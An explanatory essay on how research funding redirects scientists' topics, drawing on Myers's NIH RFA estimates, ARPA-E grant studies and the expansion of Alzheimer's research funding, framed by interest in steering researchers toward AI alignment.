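# How scientists' choice of research topics responds to funding incentives

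## How researchers choose topics and what funders can change

Most scientists at universities and non-profit institutes choose their own research topics. A government or foundation that wants more work on a particular subject can rarely assign scientists to it, so it offers money and waits for applications. Economists have studied which researchers respond to such offers, how strongly they respond, and whether the resulting work differs from what they would have done anyway. Most of the careful studies have been in biomedicine.

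Funders who want more machine learning researchers to work on AI alignment now face the same question. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. For example, they test models for deceptive behaviour and study the models' internal computations for signs of what drives it.

### Who pays, and who names the topic

A university typically pays at least part of a professor's salary and provides laboratory space. Grants pay for most of the rest, including doctoral students, technicians, equipment and materials. The economist Kyle Myers (2016) reports in *The Direction of Biomedical Science* that public bodies around the world spent about $100 billion on biomedical research and development in 2012, nearly half of it in the United States, while private spending came to roughly $168 billion. Governments supply most of the money for basic research,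 which aims more at understanding than at a product.

Researchers who apply for an investigator-initiated grant propose their own topic. A panel of other scientists scores the proposals (peer review), and the agency uses the scores to decide which to fund. Such grants were the usual kind at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research, when Myers described the system in 2019.

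With a targeted grant, the funder chooses the topic before researchers apply. The NIH's best-known type is the Request for Applications (RFA), a public call with its own budget. The RFAs that Myers studied each had roughly $2–3 million set aside for subjects as narrow as opioid abuse therapy or brain tumours in children. Researchers who don't respond to an RFA can still apply through the open route. The European Union's Horizon Europe programme relies more heavily on topics that policymakers choose.

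Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* reports that, according to NIH staff, RFA topics have both political and scientific origins. Members of Congress write requests for research on particular diseases into the agency's budget bills. After the Zika outbreak, for instance, Congress asked for work on the virus, and the NIH included the request in a broader call for countermeasures against a list of pathogens. Staff also look for "portfolio gaps", areas in which the NIH has no active grants. If they issue calls in areas where few scientists were applying, then studies of RFAs measure how researchers respond to topics they already liked less than most.

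### Why a funder might want different topics

The economic case for public funding of research goes back to Richard Nelson's 1959 article on the economics of basic science and Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow gave three reasons to expect private firms to spend too little on research. First, research is risky, and nobody can fully insure a firm against failure without weakening its incentive to succeed. Second, a finding costs the same to produce whether one factory uses it or a hundred do, so the efficient price for using it is close to zero, and at that price the discoverer would recover almost nothing. Third, firms capture only part of the value of what they learn. Arrow's example is the discovery that a metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that purpose ought to pay the discoverer, and so should an inventor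 whom the discovery prompts to test related metals and anyone who benefits from those tests. No workable patent law could trace all these obligations.

The problem is worst for basic research, because its results are used mainly in other research. Nelson later wrote in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"* that much of his original argument still held, but he conceded one major point, that firms can patent some basic results.

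As Myers points out, this implies that public money does the most good when it funds valuable work that firms neglect. If an agency pays for projects that a company would have funded anyway, it displaces private money and society gains little. This still leaves open the question of who should pick the topics.

Scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing it first. In *Toward a new economics of science* (1994), Partha Dasgupta and Paul David observed that "society does not care who is successful in solving a given scientific problem", only that somebody solves it, whereas scientists care greatly who wins and when. They may therefore rank projects differently than society would. A tenth team joining a race that nine others are already running counts its one-in-ten chance of the prize as a gain, although most of that chance comes at the expense of the other nine. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987),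 in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, had already shown formally that when the winner takes everything, too many teams end up making the same discovery. Prizes can also draw effort towards easier problems. If curing either of two diseases would earn a Nobel Prize, scientists will favour the more tractable disease even where a cure for the other would be worth far more.

It is less clear how large the gap is in practice. Myers cites a 2011 study by Bhattacharya and Packalen, which found that biomedical publications as a whole follow changes in how common diseases are, so scientists' choices are at least roughly in line with public need. Dasgupta and David were wary of intervention. According to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Toward a new economics of science*, they thought the reward system worked well but depended on a delicate balance that even minor policy changes might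 upset.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that outsiders should leave the choice of research topics to scientists. He compared research to a giant jigsaw puzzle, which helpers finish fastest when they work in sight of one another and can respond at once to each piece someone else fits. If one person directed them all, the group would be no more effective than that person alone. In Polanyi's view, scientists coordinate in the same way by responding to one another's published results, and each looks for a problem that is hard enough to stretch them but not so hard that it defeats them.

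Polanyi also argued, from the difficulty of prediction, that "you can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme about technical uses for the theory of relativity, and neither could think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Polanyi reasoned that if experts could not foresee the use of a forty-year-old theory, no planner could have steered Einstein towards it.

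Polanyi's practical evidence is thinner, resting largely on an attempt in 1945–46 by the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, to list neglected subjects for the universities. He helped compile the chemistry list, which he thought vague and trivial, and the universities took almost no notice. The attempt ended in a circular letter, so it offers little evidence of how researchers respond to grant offers. Polanyi supported moving money between fields, toward what scientists themselves judged to be the "growing points" of science.

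The history of mRNA vaccines gives some support to both Polanyi's followers and their critics. *Funding Science in an Uncertain World* (2024) recounts that other scientists overlooked key work on mRNA and coronaviruses until early 2020, when it became indispensable. Polanyi's followers can reply that no ministry would have foreseen this, but neither did the scientific community, whose opinion Polanyi trusted to judge research. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warning about economic influence seriously but holds that his main conclusions should be more moderate, which seems about right.

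Whether funders *should* steer research is a separate question from whether researchers respond to funding. A call for proposals could produce hundreds of papers on a chosen topic, and Polanyi could still be right about their value.

### A simple rule for choosing a topic

To see what a funder's offer does, suppose that a researcher gives each available topic a value and takes the topic with the highest:

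V = F + R + E − C(d)

Here F is expected funding, the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. R is expected recognition and E is enjoyment of the topic, each expressed as the sum of money the researcher would accept in its place. C is the switching cost, everything the researcher gives up by moving to a new topic: learning time, equipment, reputation, contacts, and the pleasure of being good at the work. It grows with d, the topic distance, which is how different the new project is from the researcher's earlier ones. Equipment is one of the easier parts of C to see, since a single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment routinely costs more than $100,000.

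Myers uses a fuller version of the same idea. In his model, the value of entering an RFA competition is the expected revenue minus an entry cost. The revenue depends on the money set aside, the number of rivals the scientist expects, and how closely the call resembles the scientist's past work. The entry cost also depends on that resemblance. Myers observes the money, the resemblance and the decision to apply, and infers the costs that would make those decisions sensible.

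The same offer can persuade one researcher to change topics but not another. In a hypothetical example, a funder offers a $1 million grant for work on a new topic, and every applicant has a one-in-five chance of winning it, so each applicant's expected funding is $200,000. The funder then doubles the grant. Two researchers could apply, a specialist who has spent twenty years on her present topic and a newcomer who has just finished a doctorate.

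| Invented values, in thousands of dollars | Specialist, present topic | Specialist, new topic | Newcomer, familiar topic | Newcomer, new topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected funding | 300 | 200, then 400 | 150 | 200, then 400 |
| Recognition | 200 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Enjoyment | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Switching cost | 0 | −350 | 0 | −100 |
| **Total** | **600** | **30, then 230** | **280** | **230, then 430** |

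Doubling the grant would still leave the new topic worth far less to the specialist than the $600,000 she already has. The newcomer has less to lose, and the larger grant would raise the new topic's value from $230,000 to $430,000, above the $280,000 available elsewhere. To make the specialist indifferent, the funder would have to add $570,000, her compensating differential, to the original expected funding. With a one-in-five chance of winning, that would require a grant of $3.85 million. She would also switch topics for a guaranteed $1 million.

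The elasticity of direction is how strongly researchers' choice of topic responds to a given proportional change in funding. Across a field, it depends on how many researchers are close to switching topics, as the newcomer was. The rule is crude because it treats grant money as personal income, though researchers can't spend it on personal expenses such as a house. It also treats funding and recognition as separate, though winning a large grant brings prestige.

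Funders can influence scientists' choice of topics through more than funding. A prize raises the reward for working on a topic, and training or shared equipment lowers the cost of switching to it. Agencies have mostly not tried to lower that cost. In 2019 Myers knew of no grant whose sole purpose was to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories.

### Measuring topic distance

Researchers estimate topic distance mainly from the text of papers and proposals or from the works that papers cite. Myers uses text, with a method that Lin and Wilbur published in 2007. Software identifies the topics in each document and gives every topic a weight. The weight of topic j in document x is

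w(j,x) = λ(j,x) × √(1/f(j))

where λ reflects how often the topic appears in that document and f is its frequency in the literature as a whole. To compare two documents, the software multiplies their weights for each topic and adds up the products. Two papers that both dwell on a rare virus thus score as much more alike than two papers that both mention cells.

To illustrate the scores, suppose a team's latest project was a trial of a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Going by the NIH data, an average next project would be about as similar to that trial as a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus. A closer project would resemble a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine. A more distant one would still be in virology, such as a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses.

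Citation measures compare what a researcher used to cite with what their new paper cites. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone's earlier papers cited journals A and B in the ratio 3 to 4, and the new paper cites journals B and C in the ratio 4 to 3. Listed in the order A, B, C, these are (3, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 3). A common formula, cosine similarity, multiplies the matching entries, adds the products and divides by the product of the two vector lengths (5 × 5), which gives 16/25, or 0.64. The distance is one minus that, 0.36. It ranges from 0, when the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, to 1, when it cites none of them.

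Measures based on published papers leave out researchers who tried to change topics and failed. Text measures can include these attempts when applied to proposals, but applicants have a strong incentive to copy the wording of the funding call.

### Selection and treatment

Suppose the winners of a grant for research on childhood brain tumours publish more on that subject than other cancer researchers do. The grant may have changed what they work on (treatment), or the people who applied for it may already have been moving towards the subject (selection). Comparing winners with everyone else does not separate the two effects.

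Myers isolates the effect of a grant by using an accident of NIH budgeting. Review panels organised by scientific field score the proposals, but institutes organised largely by disease fund them, and some institutes have more money than others in a given year. Two scientists can therefore submit proposals of equal quality and face different chances of funding, for reasons unrelated to either of them. If their later work diverges, the grant is the likely cause. The method applies only to people who chose to apply. A programme might do most of its good by attracting researchers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and a comparison among applicants would miss that.

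Many large programmes have no comparison that would show their effect on research. The BRAIN Initiative, a US neuroscience effort launched under President Obama, involved six federal agencies and more than twenty other organisations. Myers notes that it is hard even to define which fields the initiative affected, let alone estimate how they would have developed without it.

### The competing views

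One view is that established scientists are expensive to redirect. Myers's NIH estimates imply a cost of roughly $4 million for a topic change of a commonly observed size. Others reply that well-designed programmes do redirect research, or that fields change direction mainly through newcomers. Still others think grant money matters less than recognition and curiosity, the available tools, data and computing power, or, in AI, industry pay. The disagreements are about whether funding changes the work itself or only how it is described, which forms of support make a difference, and whether the redirected work is any good, given the pivot penalty (the fall in a paper's impact as its topic moves away from the author's earlier work).

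## The view that established scientists are expensive to redirect

Most of the evidence for this view comes from one study, Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science*. In the 2020 published version, Myers concluded that scientists require a large amount of expected funding to work on even slightly different topics. He inferred this from the choices of NIH scientists, who passed over nearly all the targeted grants they could have applied for.

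### The calls and the scientists who could answer them

Each RFA is a one-time competition with its own review panel. Myers reproduces one for new technologies to study the human microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body. The average NIH award in his data paid about $400,000 in its first year, so a typical RFA budget of $2–3 million would cover the first year of five to seven projects. Scientists who lose can revise their proposals and resubmit them through the open route.

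The NIH was using targeted calls more and more when Myers described them in 2019, but it has since begun to rely on them less. In 2025 the agency started listing "highlighted topics", subjects that its institutes would like to see studied, and it directs researchers to the general announcements for investigator-initiated grants. A scientist who responds to one of these listings in 2026 therefore competes in the open pool, so Myers's estimates for RFAs don't apply directly.

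Myers linked NIH application records to the papers that applicants had published before and after applying. About 140,000 scientists could have entered the competitions, and roughly 16,000 people applied to the NIH for funding of some kind in a given year. Pairing scientists with calls produced 20.2 million combinations, and the scientist applied in only about one in every 1,800 of them.

The RFA applicants were mostly well established. In the sample Myers used to study the results of grants, they had published an average of 17 papers as first or last author, which in biomedicine usually means the person who did most of the work or the head of the laboratory. They had received their first R01, the NIH's standard research grant, about eight years earlier. New investigators made up 20% of RFA applicants, compared with 26% of open-route applicants.

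To measure topic distance, Myers compared the text of each scientist's earlier papers with the text of the call, using the weighted topic scores described in the previous section. For scientists who applied, he also compared their earlier papers with their proposals. The two comparisons gave different distances because a broad call leaves applicants some room to propose work close to what they already do. Myers used the relationship between the two distances among applicants to predict how far each non-applicant would have had to move.

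### How Myers infers a price from who applies

He first supposes that changing topics costs nothing. If an RFA then offered a better expected payoff than the open competition, scientists would enter it until the added competition removed the advantage. If an advantage persists, something must be keeping scientists out. Economists reason the same way about industries with high fixed costs, where profit margins stay high because entry is expensive.

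Such an advantage seems to exist at the NIH. Myers (2024) notes in a set of teaching slides, *The Economics of Science*, that RFA applications are less similar to the applicants' earlier work than open applications are, but are more likely to win and bring larger awards. In the 2020 appendix, first-year awards are about 9% larger for RFAs, or 22% larger when Myers compares awards to the same scientist. ACSH, a US science advocacy group that summarised an earlier version of the study, reports a total premium of about 65% for changing course. Most of a premium that size would have to come from better odds of winning. The better odds seem to depend on comparing applications within the same research area and year, because the raw win rates in one of Myers's samples were slightly lower for RFAs (47%) than for open applications (50%).

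The premium gives only a rough measure of the cost of moving, since scientists may like or dislike an RFA for reasons unrelated to topic distance. Myers therefore also modelled each scientist's decision about each call. In simplified form, the equation is

Pr(apply) = α + σS + φP − δN + other characteristics

where S is the similarity between the scientist's past work and the call, P is the purse (the money set aside) and N is the number of rivals the scientist expects. The coefficients σ, φ and δ measure how strongly each of these affects the decision, and α is a constant. Myers also allowed for differences between scientists, years and NIH institutes, so that someone who applies for everything doesn't distort the result.

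It is hard to account for how many rivals scientists expected, because nobody recorded their expectations. The actual number of applicants is a poor substitute. If a call has some attraction that the data don't capture, more scientists will apply, and it will look as though they enjoy competition. Leaving rivals out also distorts the results. A call that offers more money attracts more competitors, which offsets part of its appeal, so scientists seem less interested in money than they are.

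Myers used a method that the economist Patrick Bajari and colleagues published in 2010. He first estimated each scientist's probability of applying from only the purse and the scientist's similarity to the call. For each scientist, he added up the probabilities for all the others to get the number of rivals that a well-informed applicant would expect, and estimated the equation again with that number included. The method assumes that other people's similarity to a call affects a scientist's decision only by making those people more likely to apply. That assumption would fail if, for example, specialists in the subject persuaded their colleagues to enter.

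Including rivals raised the estimated effect of money by 73% to 91% across several versions of the model, but similarity still mattered much more. Myers compared the two in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average. Being one standard deviation more similar to a call raised the chance of applying as much as three to six standard deviations of extra money did, depending on how he scored similarity.

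Most of the effect of similarity comes from the scientists whose work is closest to the call. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. In practice, even a scientist at the 80th percentile is unlikely to apply.

With these estimates, Myers can calculate how much money makes up for a given loss of similarity. If a call moves away from a scientist's past work by ΔS, the chance of applying falls by σ × ΔS. An increase in the purse of ΔP raises it by φ × ΔP. The two cancel when φ × ΔP = σ × ΔS, and the elasticity is the proportional change in similarity divided by the proportional change in money:

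(ΔS / S) ÷ (ΔP / P) = (φ × P) / (σ × S)

Myers estimates that a 10% increase in expected funding would persuade a scientist to accept a funding call about 1% less similar to their earlier work, an elasticity of about 0.1.

### What the different figures measure

Myers revised the study over several years, and people who cite it often quote different numbers for what seems to be the same quantity. The table lists the main numbers.

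| Version | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 doctoral dissertation | $1.6 million; elasticity of about 0.25–0.6 | Expected grant value needed for a change of one standard deviation; responsiveness to funding |
| Myers, 2018 working paper | Fourfold increase, or an extra $1 million a year | Funding needed for a change of one standard deviation |
| Myers, 2019 article for general readers | Roughly $4 million | Funding a scientist would expect in return for a 30% change |
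| Myers, appendix to the 2020 article | Fourfold increase in expected funding | The increase that a scientist values as much as staying one standard deviation closer to past work |
| Myers, 2024 slides | Elasticity of about 0.1 | Percentage change in similarity for each 1% change in expected funding |

The figures from 2018 onwards appear to be one estimate in different units. ACSH treats a change of one standard deviation as a move to work about 30% less similar, and says an RFA grant usually lasts four years, so an extra $1 million a year comes to $4 million. The elasticity of 0.1 also fits if it holds for large changes, since a 30% change would then require 300% more expected funding, or four times the original amount.

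The dissertation is harder to reconcile with the rest because its elasticity of 0.25–0.6 implies that the same 30% change would take only 50–120% more funding. Myers used NIH data throughout, so the gap probably reflects his modelling choices more than any difference between the scientists. The published article should take precedence because it was peer reviewed. Still, the result shifted so much during revision that it is better evidence that redirecting scientists is expensive than of exactly how much it costs.

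One standard deviation is a small change that few people outside a field would notice. In the earlier virology example, Myers estimates that the scientist who tested a Zika vaccine would need a fourfold increase in expected funding to be indifferent between a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine and a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus. Both are vaccine studies in monkeys. In his parallel example from economics, a researcher who has studied the advantages of size in drug discovery could write another paper on size or turn to experience and alliances between drug companies.

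The fourfold increase is in expected funding, so the grant itself need not be four times as large. A 20% chance of $1 million is worth $200,000, while a 40% chance of $2 million is worth $800,000, even though the grant is only twice as large. A funder can therefore reach the same expected value by making larger awards, funding a higher share of applicants, or both.

However, the funder's total cost may rise more than fourfold. With ten applicants, the original offer pays for two grants at a total of $2 million. If nobody else applies, the improved offer pays for four grants of $2 million each, or $8 million. But more money attracts more applicants, which lowers everyone's chance of winning. ACSH reports Myers's estimate that scientists wanted about $80,000 more funding for each additional competitor. A funder could limit the added competition by restricting who may apply.

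### What happened after the grant

Winning an RFA changed what scientists worked on, at least for a while. Myers used the differences between NIH institute budgets described earlier to compare winners with similar applicants who lost. These differences had a large effect on who won. An increase of one standard deviation in his measure of distance from available funding lowered an RFA applicant's chance of winning by 17 to 21 percentage points. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Myers also found that the quality of papers from targeted grants was at least comparable with that of papers from open grants.

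Myers reported in 2019 that both differences faded after four to five years. That is about the length of a typical RFA grant, so the change in direction seems to have lasted roughly as long as the funding. In his 2024 slides, he answers "yes" to whether redirections persist, but he gives no duration, and the appendix charts cover only the five years after the decision. A shift that lasts for most of that period could count as either persistent or temporary. The 2019 account is more specific and probably safer to rely on.

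Myers measured the gap between winners and losers, so the effect could have faded because losers moved towards the topic later, even if winners did not return to their old subjects. Some losers may have moved by resubmitting their proposals through the open route. The NIH records do not link a failed RFA application to its later resubmission, so Myers could not easily tell how often this happened. If it was common, the calls had a more lasting influence on applicants than the comparison suggests.

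Myers also studied whole subjects, which he identified using Medical Subject Headings, the terms the US National Library of Medicine uses to index biomedical papers. In the published article, he compared headings that appeared in an RFA with headings that did not. He excluded headings that appeared in more than one RFA so that repeated funding would not distort the comparison. In his dissertation, he estimated that targeted science increased by about 10%.

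A 10% increase in work on a subject is a respectable result for a single funding call of $2–3 million, but redirecting individual scientists could still be expensive. The subject can grow because specialists do more of their existing work, or because a few scientists in related areas change their topics slightly.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

The NIH aims RFAs at neglected areas. Thomas Insel, then director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said his institute also used them for high-risk work that might do badly in ordinary peer review. If scientists avoid these subjects because they find them dull or unpromising, part of the premium compensates them for working on an unappealing subject, and the estimates overstate the cost of moving between topics.

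Requests from Congress may work in the opposite direction. Research published by Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat in 2015 indicates that lobbying by patient groups drives many of these requests and tends to be heavier where the burden of disease and the scientific opportunities are greater. Scientists may already like such topics and so need less money to take them up. Myers expects the breadth of most calls to dilute this influence. He also reports in his slides that RFAs do not seem to favour fashionable topics. On balance, the choice of neglected topics is more likely to have raised his cost estimate than lowered it.

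Each RFA offers only one amount of funding, so Myers could not observe how the same scientists would have responded to the same RFA with more money behind it. He had to compare different RFAs. If the NIH tends to put more money behind subjects that scientists dislike, money will appear to have less influence than it does, and the model cannot fully correct for this bias.

Myers also assumes that scientists see every RFA and decide whether it is worth entering. But a virologist may never read an RFA about opioid addiction. In the model, the virologist's failure to apply would count as evidence of a high switching cost, when the actual cause was not knowing about the RFA. This matters to a funder because advertising a programme is much cheaper than quadrupling its grants. Application records don't show how many of the scientists who didn't apply had considered the RFA.

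The $4 million figure is also far larger than anything the NIH offered. It exceeds the whole budget of a typical RFA, and Myers notes that none of the agency's common grants is that large. He extrapolated it from the pattern he saw among much smaller sums. Large offers might work better than that pattern predicts, because a scientist could use one to re-equip a laboratory and hire people who already know the new subject. They might also work worse, if the scientists who turn down smaller offers are the ones most attached to their topics.

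RFAs are also mostly one-off calls. Winners can apply to renew their grants, but the NIH may not issue another call on the subject. A scientist who spends two years learning a new field for a four-year grant risks interest in it having passed by the time the grant ends. Part of the price Myers estimated may be compensation for that risk, and a funder that committed for ten or fifteen years might pay less. According to ACSH, Myers thinks lasting change would probably need "much larger, sustained levels of investments". He also cautions in his slides that the findings apply to RFAs on the scale the NIH used at the time. People who point to larger and more actively managed programmes, such as ARPA-E, the US agency for high-risk energy research, can therefore accept his estimates without accepting that all redirection is expensive.

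The dollar figures are amounts of grant money, not what scientists personally lose by changing topics. If a scientist values each dollar of grant funding as much as 10 cents of personal income, a $4 million grant compensates for a personal loss of $400,000. The funder also gets research for its $4 million, so the only waste is the difference in value between that research and what the same money would have bought elsewhere. In 2018 Myers judged that, at the NIH's then-current levels of targeting, the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were "quite similar".

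The persistence result rests on narrower evidence than the cost estimates because it comes only from applicants, most of whom already worked close to the subject. Specialists in childhood brain tumours who win a grant to study childhood brain tumours need to change little, so the modest shift in their topics is not surprising. Their behaviour tells us little about what a scientist from a distant field would do after a larger and more costly move.

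Perhaps the most important limitation for a funder is that RFAs pay for projects, so they increase F, the expected funding in the previous section's rule, but do little to lower C, the switching cost. Myers estimated how large F must be to outweigh C, not how much it would cost to reduce C directly. A year's salary for retraining, access to someone else's equipment or an introduction to collaborators might achieve more per dollar than a larger research grant. His data can't be used to test this, because the funders he studied offered almost no support of this kind.

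Making it cheaper to change topics could have a drawback as well. Myers discusses a 2011 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which scientists divide their effort between a technology that people want now and another that they may want later. Suppose a scientist has improved the second technology. Let p be the chance that demand shifts to it, v the chance that someone else improves it further and takes the reward, and λ the proportional gain from each improvement. The scientist's expected reward is

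p × (1 − v) × (1 + λ)

Society benefits whoever wins, so it also counts the case in which a rival builds on the first improvement:

p × (1 − v) × (1 + λ) + p × v × (1 + λ)²

With invented values of p = 0.4, v = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, the scientist's reward is 0.30 and the value to society is 0.75. The gap is proportionally smaller for the technology already in demand, because its discoverer gets paid at once. Scientists will therefore work too much on subjects that pay today and neglect those that may matter later.

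High switching costs limit this crowding by keeping some scientists in unfashionable fields that may turn out to be valuable. If a funder made it easier to move to any topic, more scientists might move to popular ones. Support tied to a particular neglected subject would avoid much of that problem. Myers says he would love to see a thesis on how close the actual costs of changing topics are to the level best for society.

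## The view that well-designed programmes do redirect research

Myers estimated the price of redirecting scientists using funding calls that offered little besides money. Scientists still had to hear about an RFA, learn the new subject and satisfy a panel of specialists. A funder could also have its staff recruit researchers from other fields and help them overcome these obstacles. The argument that this works rests mainly on two US examples: an energy agency that Congress set up to back risky ideas, and a rapid expansion of funding for Alzheimer's research.

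### Energy researchers before and after a grant

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E) is a small part of the US Department of Energy. Congress modelled it on DARPA, the defence agency that paid for the forerunner of the internet. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the law exempts ARPA-E from many federal rules and makes it relatively independent of the rest of the department. E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* reports that ARPA-E has given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects since it was first funded in 2009. That is about $2.5 million per project.

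*Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether grants like these change what academics study. The researchers collected data on grants from the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most kinds of academic science outside medicine. They matched the scientists who won the grants with similar scientists as controls, and used the text of both groups' papers to measure how close their work was to the topic of the grant.

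Suppose a chemist wins a grant for research on batteries. Her earlier papers score 0.20 for similarity to the grant's topic, and so do those of her matched control. A few years later, her papers score 0.35 and the control's score 0.25. Her work has moved 0.15 closer to the topic, but the control's has moved 0.05 closer without the grant, perhaps because batteries have become a popular subject. The estimated effect of the grant is the difference, 0.10.

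Popp and his colleagues found that after funding, scientists' work moved closer to the grant topic than the work of their matched controls did. The shift was largest for ARPA-E, which explicitly tries to bring new scientists into clean energy. It was smaller for general calls from the NSF's regular directorates, which cover broad areas of science. Popp and his colleagues conclude that agencies can attract new researchers to a topic when they set out to do so.

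This is some of the first evidence from outside the health sciences, though it comes from a recent working paper that has not yet been peer reviewed. Popp and his colleagues measured how far scientists' research shifted after they won a grant, while Myers estimated how much money it would take to make scientists apply. The ARPA-E result therefore can't be converted into an elasticity and compared with his.

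The two studies may not conflict. ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank that works on technology policy, puts a typical ARPA-E award at about $3–4 million, close to the $4 million that Myers estimated for a 30% change of topic. An award of that size could cover the cost of switching if applicants were certain to win it. But Myers's figure is for expected funding, and at one-in-ten odds a $4 million award is worth only $400,000 to an applicant. If ARPA-E attracts scientists from distant topics at similar odds, something other than money is probably helping.

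It also matters which researchers move into a funded field. When the Sloan Foundation gave the project $349,380, it described two possibilities in its grant notice, *Syracuse University* (2020). Established researchers might drop their old subjects for the new priority, which would speed up one field and slow down another, or early-career researchers might enter the field because funding is available. Comparing publication records before and after a grant tells us most about the first group, because a scientist without earlier papers has no previous direction to compare.

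### What ARPA-E does differently

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, identify two main elements of the ARPA model: a flexible organisation, and programme directors with unusual authority to design programmes and to choose and manage projects. All four authors had worked on the National Academies review of ARPA-E, so they knew the agency well but were not entirely detached from it.

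The directors come from industry and universities and stay for three or four years. According to ITIF, they spend much of that time talking to researchers and inventors to find the "white space" between existing lines of work, and then build a time-limited programme to fill it. These conversations could reach scientists who never look at funding calls outside their field. A materials scientist who has spent a day at a workshop with a programme director knows that the call exists and has some idea whether her skills would be useful.

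Directors also have more freedom than a peer review panel to take a chance on an outsider. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) found that ARPA-E directors tended to favour proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer rated the idea highly, and that the agency therefore funded more uncertain and creative work.

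This would help an applicant from another field. Suppose three reviewers score two proposals out of five. A specialist's safe proposal gets 4, 4 and 4. An outsider's proposal gets 5, 5 and 1, because the third reviewer doubts that the applicant knows the subject. An agency that ranks proposals by average score will choose the specialist, 4.0 to 3.7. An ARPA-E director can decide that the third reviewer's doubts are manageable and fund the outsider. If scientists expect this, an outsider's better chance of winning raises the expected value of applying, even though the award is no larger.

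Active management after the award probably matters. A scientist with an ordinary grant can drift back towards familiar questions as long as the final report looks reasonable. That is harder if a programme director checks the project against agreed targets and can change or end it.

These explanations are plausible, but no one has tested them separately. ARPA-E differs from the NSF in staff, selection process, award size and applied focus all at once. A funder that copied only the larger awards, or only the workshops, might get very little of the effect.

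Part of the gap between ARPA-E and the NSF may also come from who chooses the topic. Scientists who propose their own topics, as in most general calls, usually stay near what they already know. Someone whose earlier papers score 0.80 for similarity to her own proposal has little room to move closer. ARPA-E chooses the area first, so its winners can start further from their proposals. The NSF result therefore shows what happens when a funder isn't trying to redirect anyone. Comparing ARPA-E with other calls that name a topic in advance would be a better test of its particular design.

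The effects of energy grants can also take a long time to appear. Popp (2015) found in *Using Scientific Publications to Evaluate Government R&D Spending* that an extra $1 million of government energy research funding led to one or two more publications, with lags of up to ten years. He found no sign that larger increases produced fewer papers per dollar, but some evidence that the additional papers were cited less. An evaluation that stops a few years after a grant could miss much of the work the grant funded.

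ARPA-E's future is less certain than that timescale requires. President Trump has repeatedly tried to eliminate the agency or cut its budget, which has ranged from about $200 million to $450 million a year. In August 2026 a National Academies committee urged Congress to fund it reliably, according to Lowry's *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*. Grist reports that the committee also found that around 40% of ARPA-E grants led other companies to enter a technology after a startup had shown it was feasible. That is encouraging for the agency's commercial aims, but it is little evidence of whether academics changed their research. Chris Bataille, a clean energy specialist at Columbia University who was not on the committee, told Grist that the point was to support "very talented people who could be doing other things". Because they have good alternatives, such people are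 likely to be wary of moving into a field whose main funder might disappear.

### The expansion of Alzheimer's research

The Alzheimer's expansion involved much more money, most of which went through the National Institute on Aging, which leads the NIH's research on dementia. The Duke Chronicle's *Alzheimer's research just got a $425 million funding boost* (2018) describes one annual increase, which followed a period of relatively stagnant funding.

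Scientists who moved into Alzheimer's research for the funding were joining a field with a long record of disappointment. James Burke, a neurologist at Duke University, told the student newspaper that more than 100 clinical trials had failed to bring a drug to market. The most recent Alzheimer's treatment then on sale in the United States dated from 2003. Some scientists, though, may have seen this record as a sign that the field needed new ideas.

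Of the 695 researchers who received awards in fiscal years 2015–2018, 38% (about 264) were new to the field, and 59% of those newcomers (about 156) were established investigators from other disciplines. These established outsiders made up more than a fifth of all awardees. There should have been far fewer of them if switching costs kept nearly all experienced scientists in their old fields.

The institute's staff recognised that a larger budget would not be enough. In Silverberg and colleagues' *innovative ideas and investigators* (2019), they identified a lack of preliminary data as a major barrier for new investigators and people from other fields. These early results show reviewers that a project is likely to work, but an outsider may be unable to produce them without already having funding.

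The Alzheimer's Association, a US charity, offers a grant to address this problem. According to *About the AARG-NTF research grant*, the charity invites applications from investigators who are new to dementia research, including people who have not worked in neuroscience. They can use the money to collect pilot data, test procedures and develop hypotheses, so that they can later apply to the NIH or another large funder. The grant thus lowers the switching cost directly, which an RFA does not.

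The awardee figures are striking, but they have no comparison group. Every field gains some people each year, and we don't know how many newcomers this one would have attracted without the expansion. The 38% share of newcomers could be the same as before the expansion or much higher. Suppose an institute made 100 awards a year before the expansion and 250 after it. If 38% went to newcomers in both periods, the money would have brought in 57 more newcomers a year without making the field any more attractive to outsiders than to insiders. If the share had previously been 15%, the expansion would look much more like a successful attempt to recruit outsiders.

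Much also depends on who counts as new. If newcomers are identified by their past grants, they could include a neuroscientist who had studied the proteins involved in Alzheimer's for years but had never won a grant for Alzheimer's research. She would barely have to change her topic. A heart specialist who started to study blood flow in dementia would be making a larger change. Counting both as newcomers hides this difference in the size of the change, which Myers tried to price.

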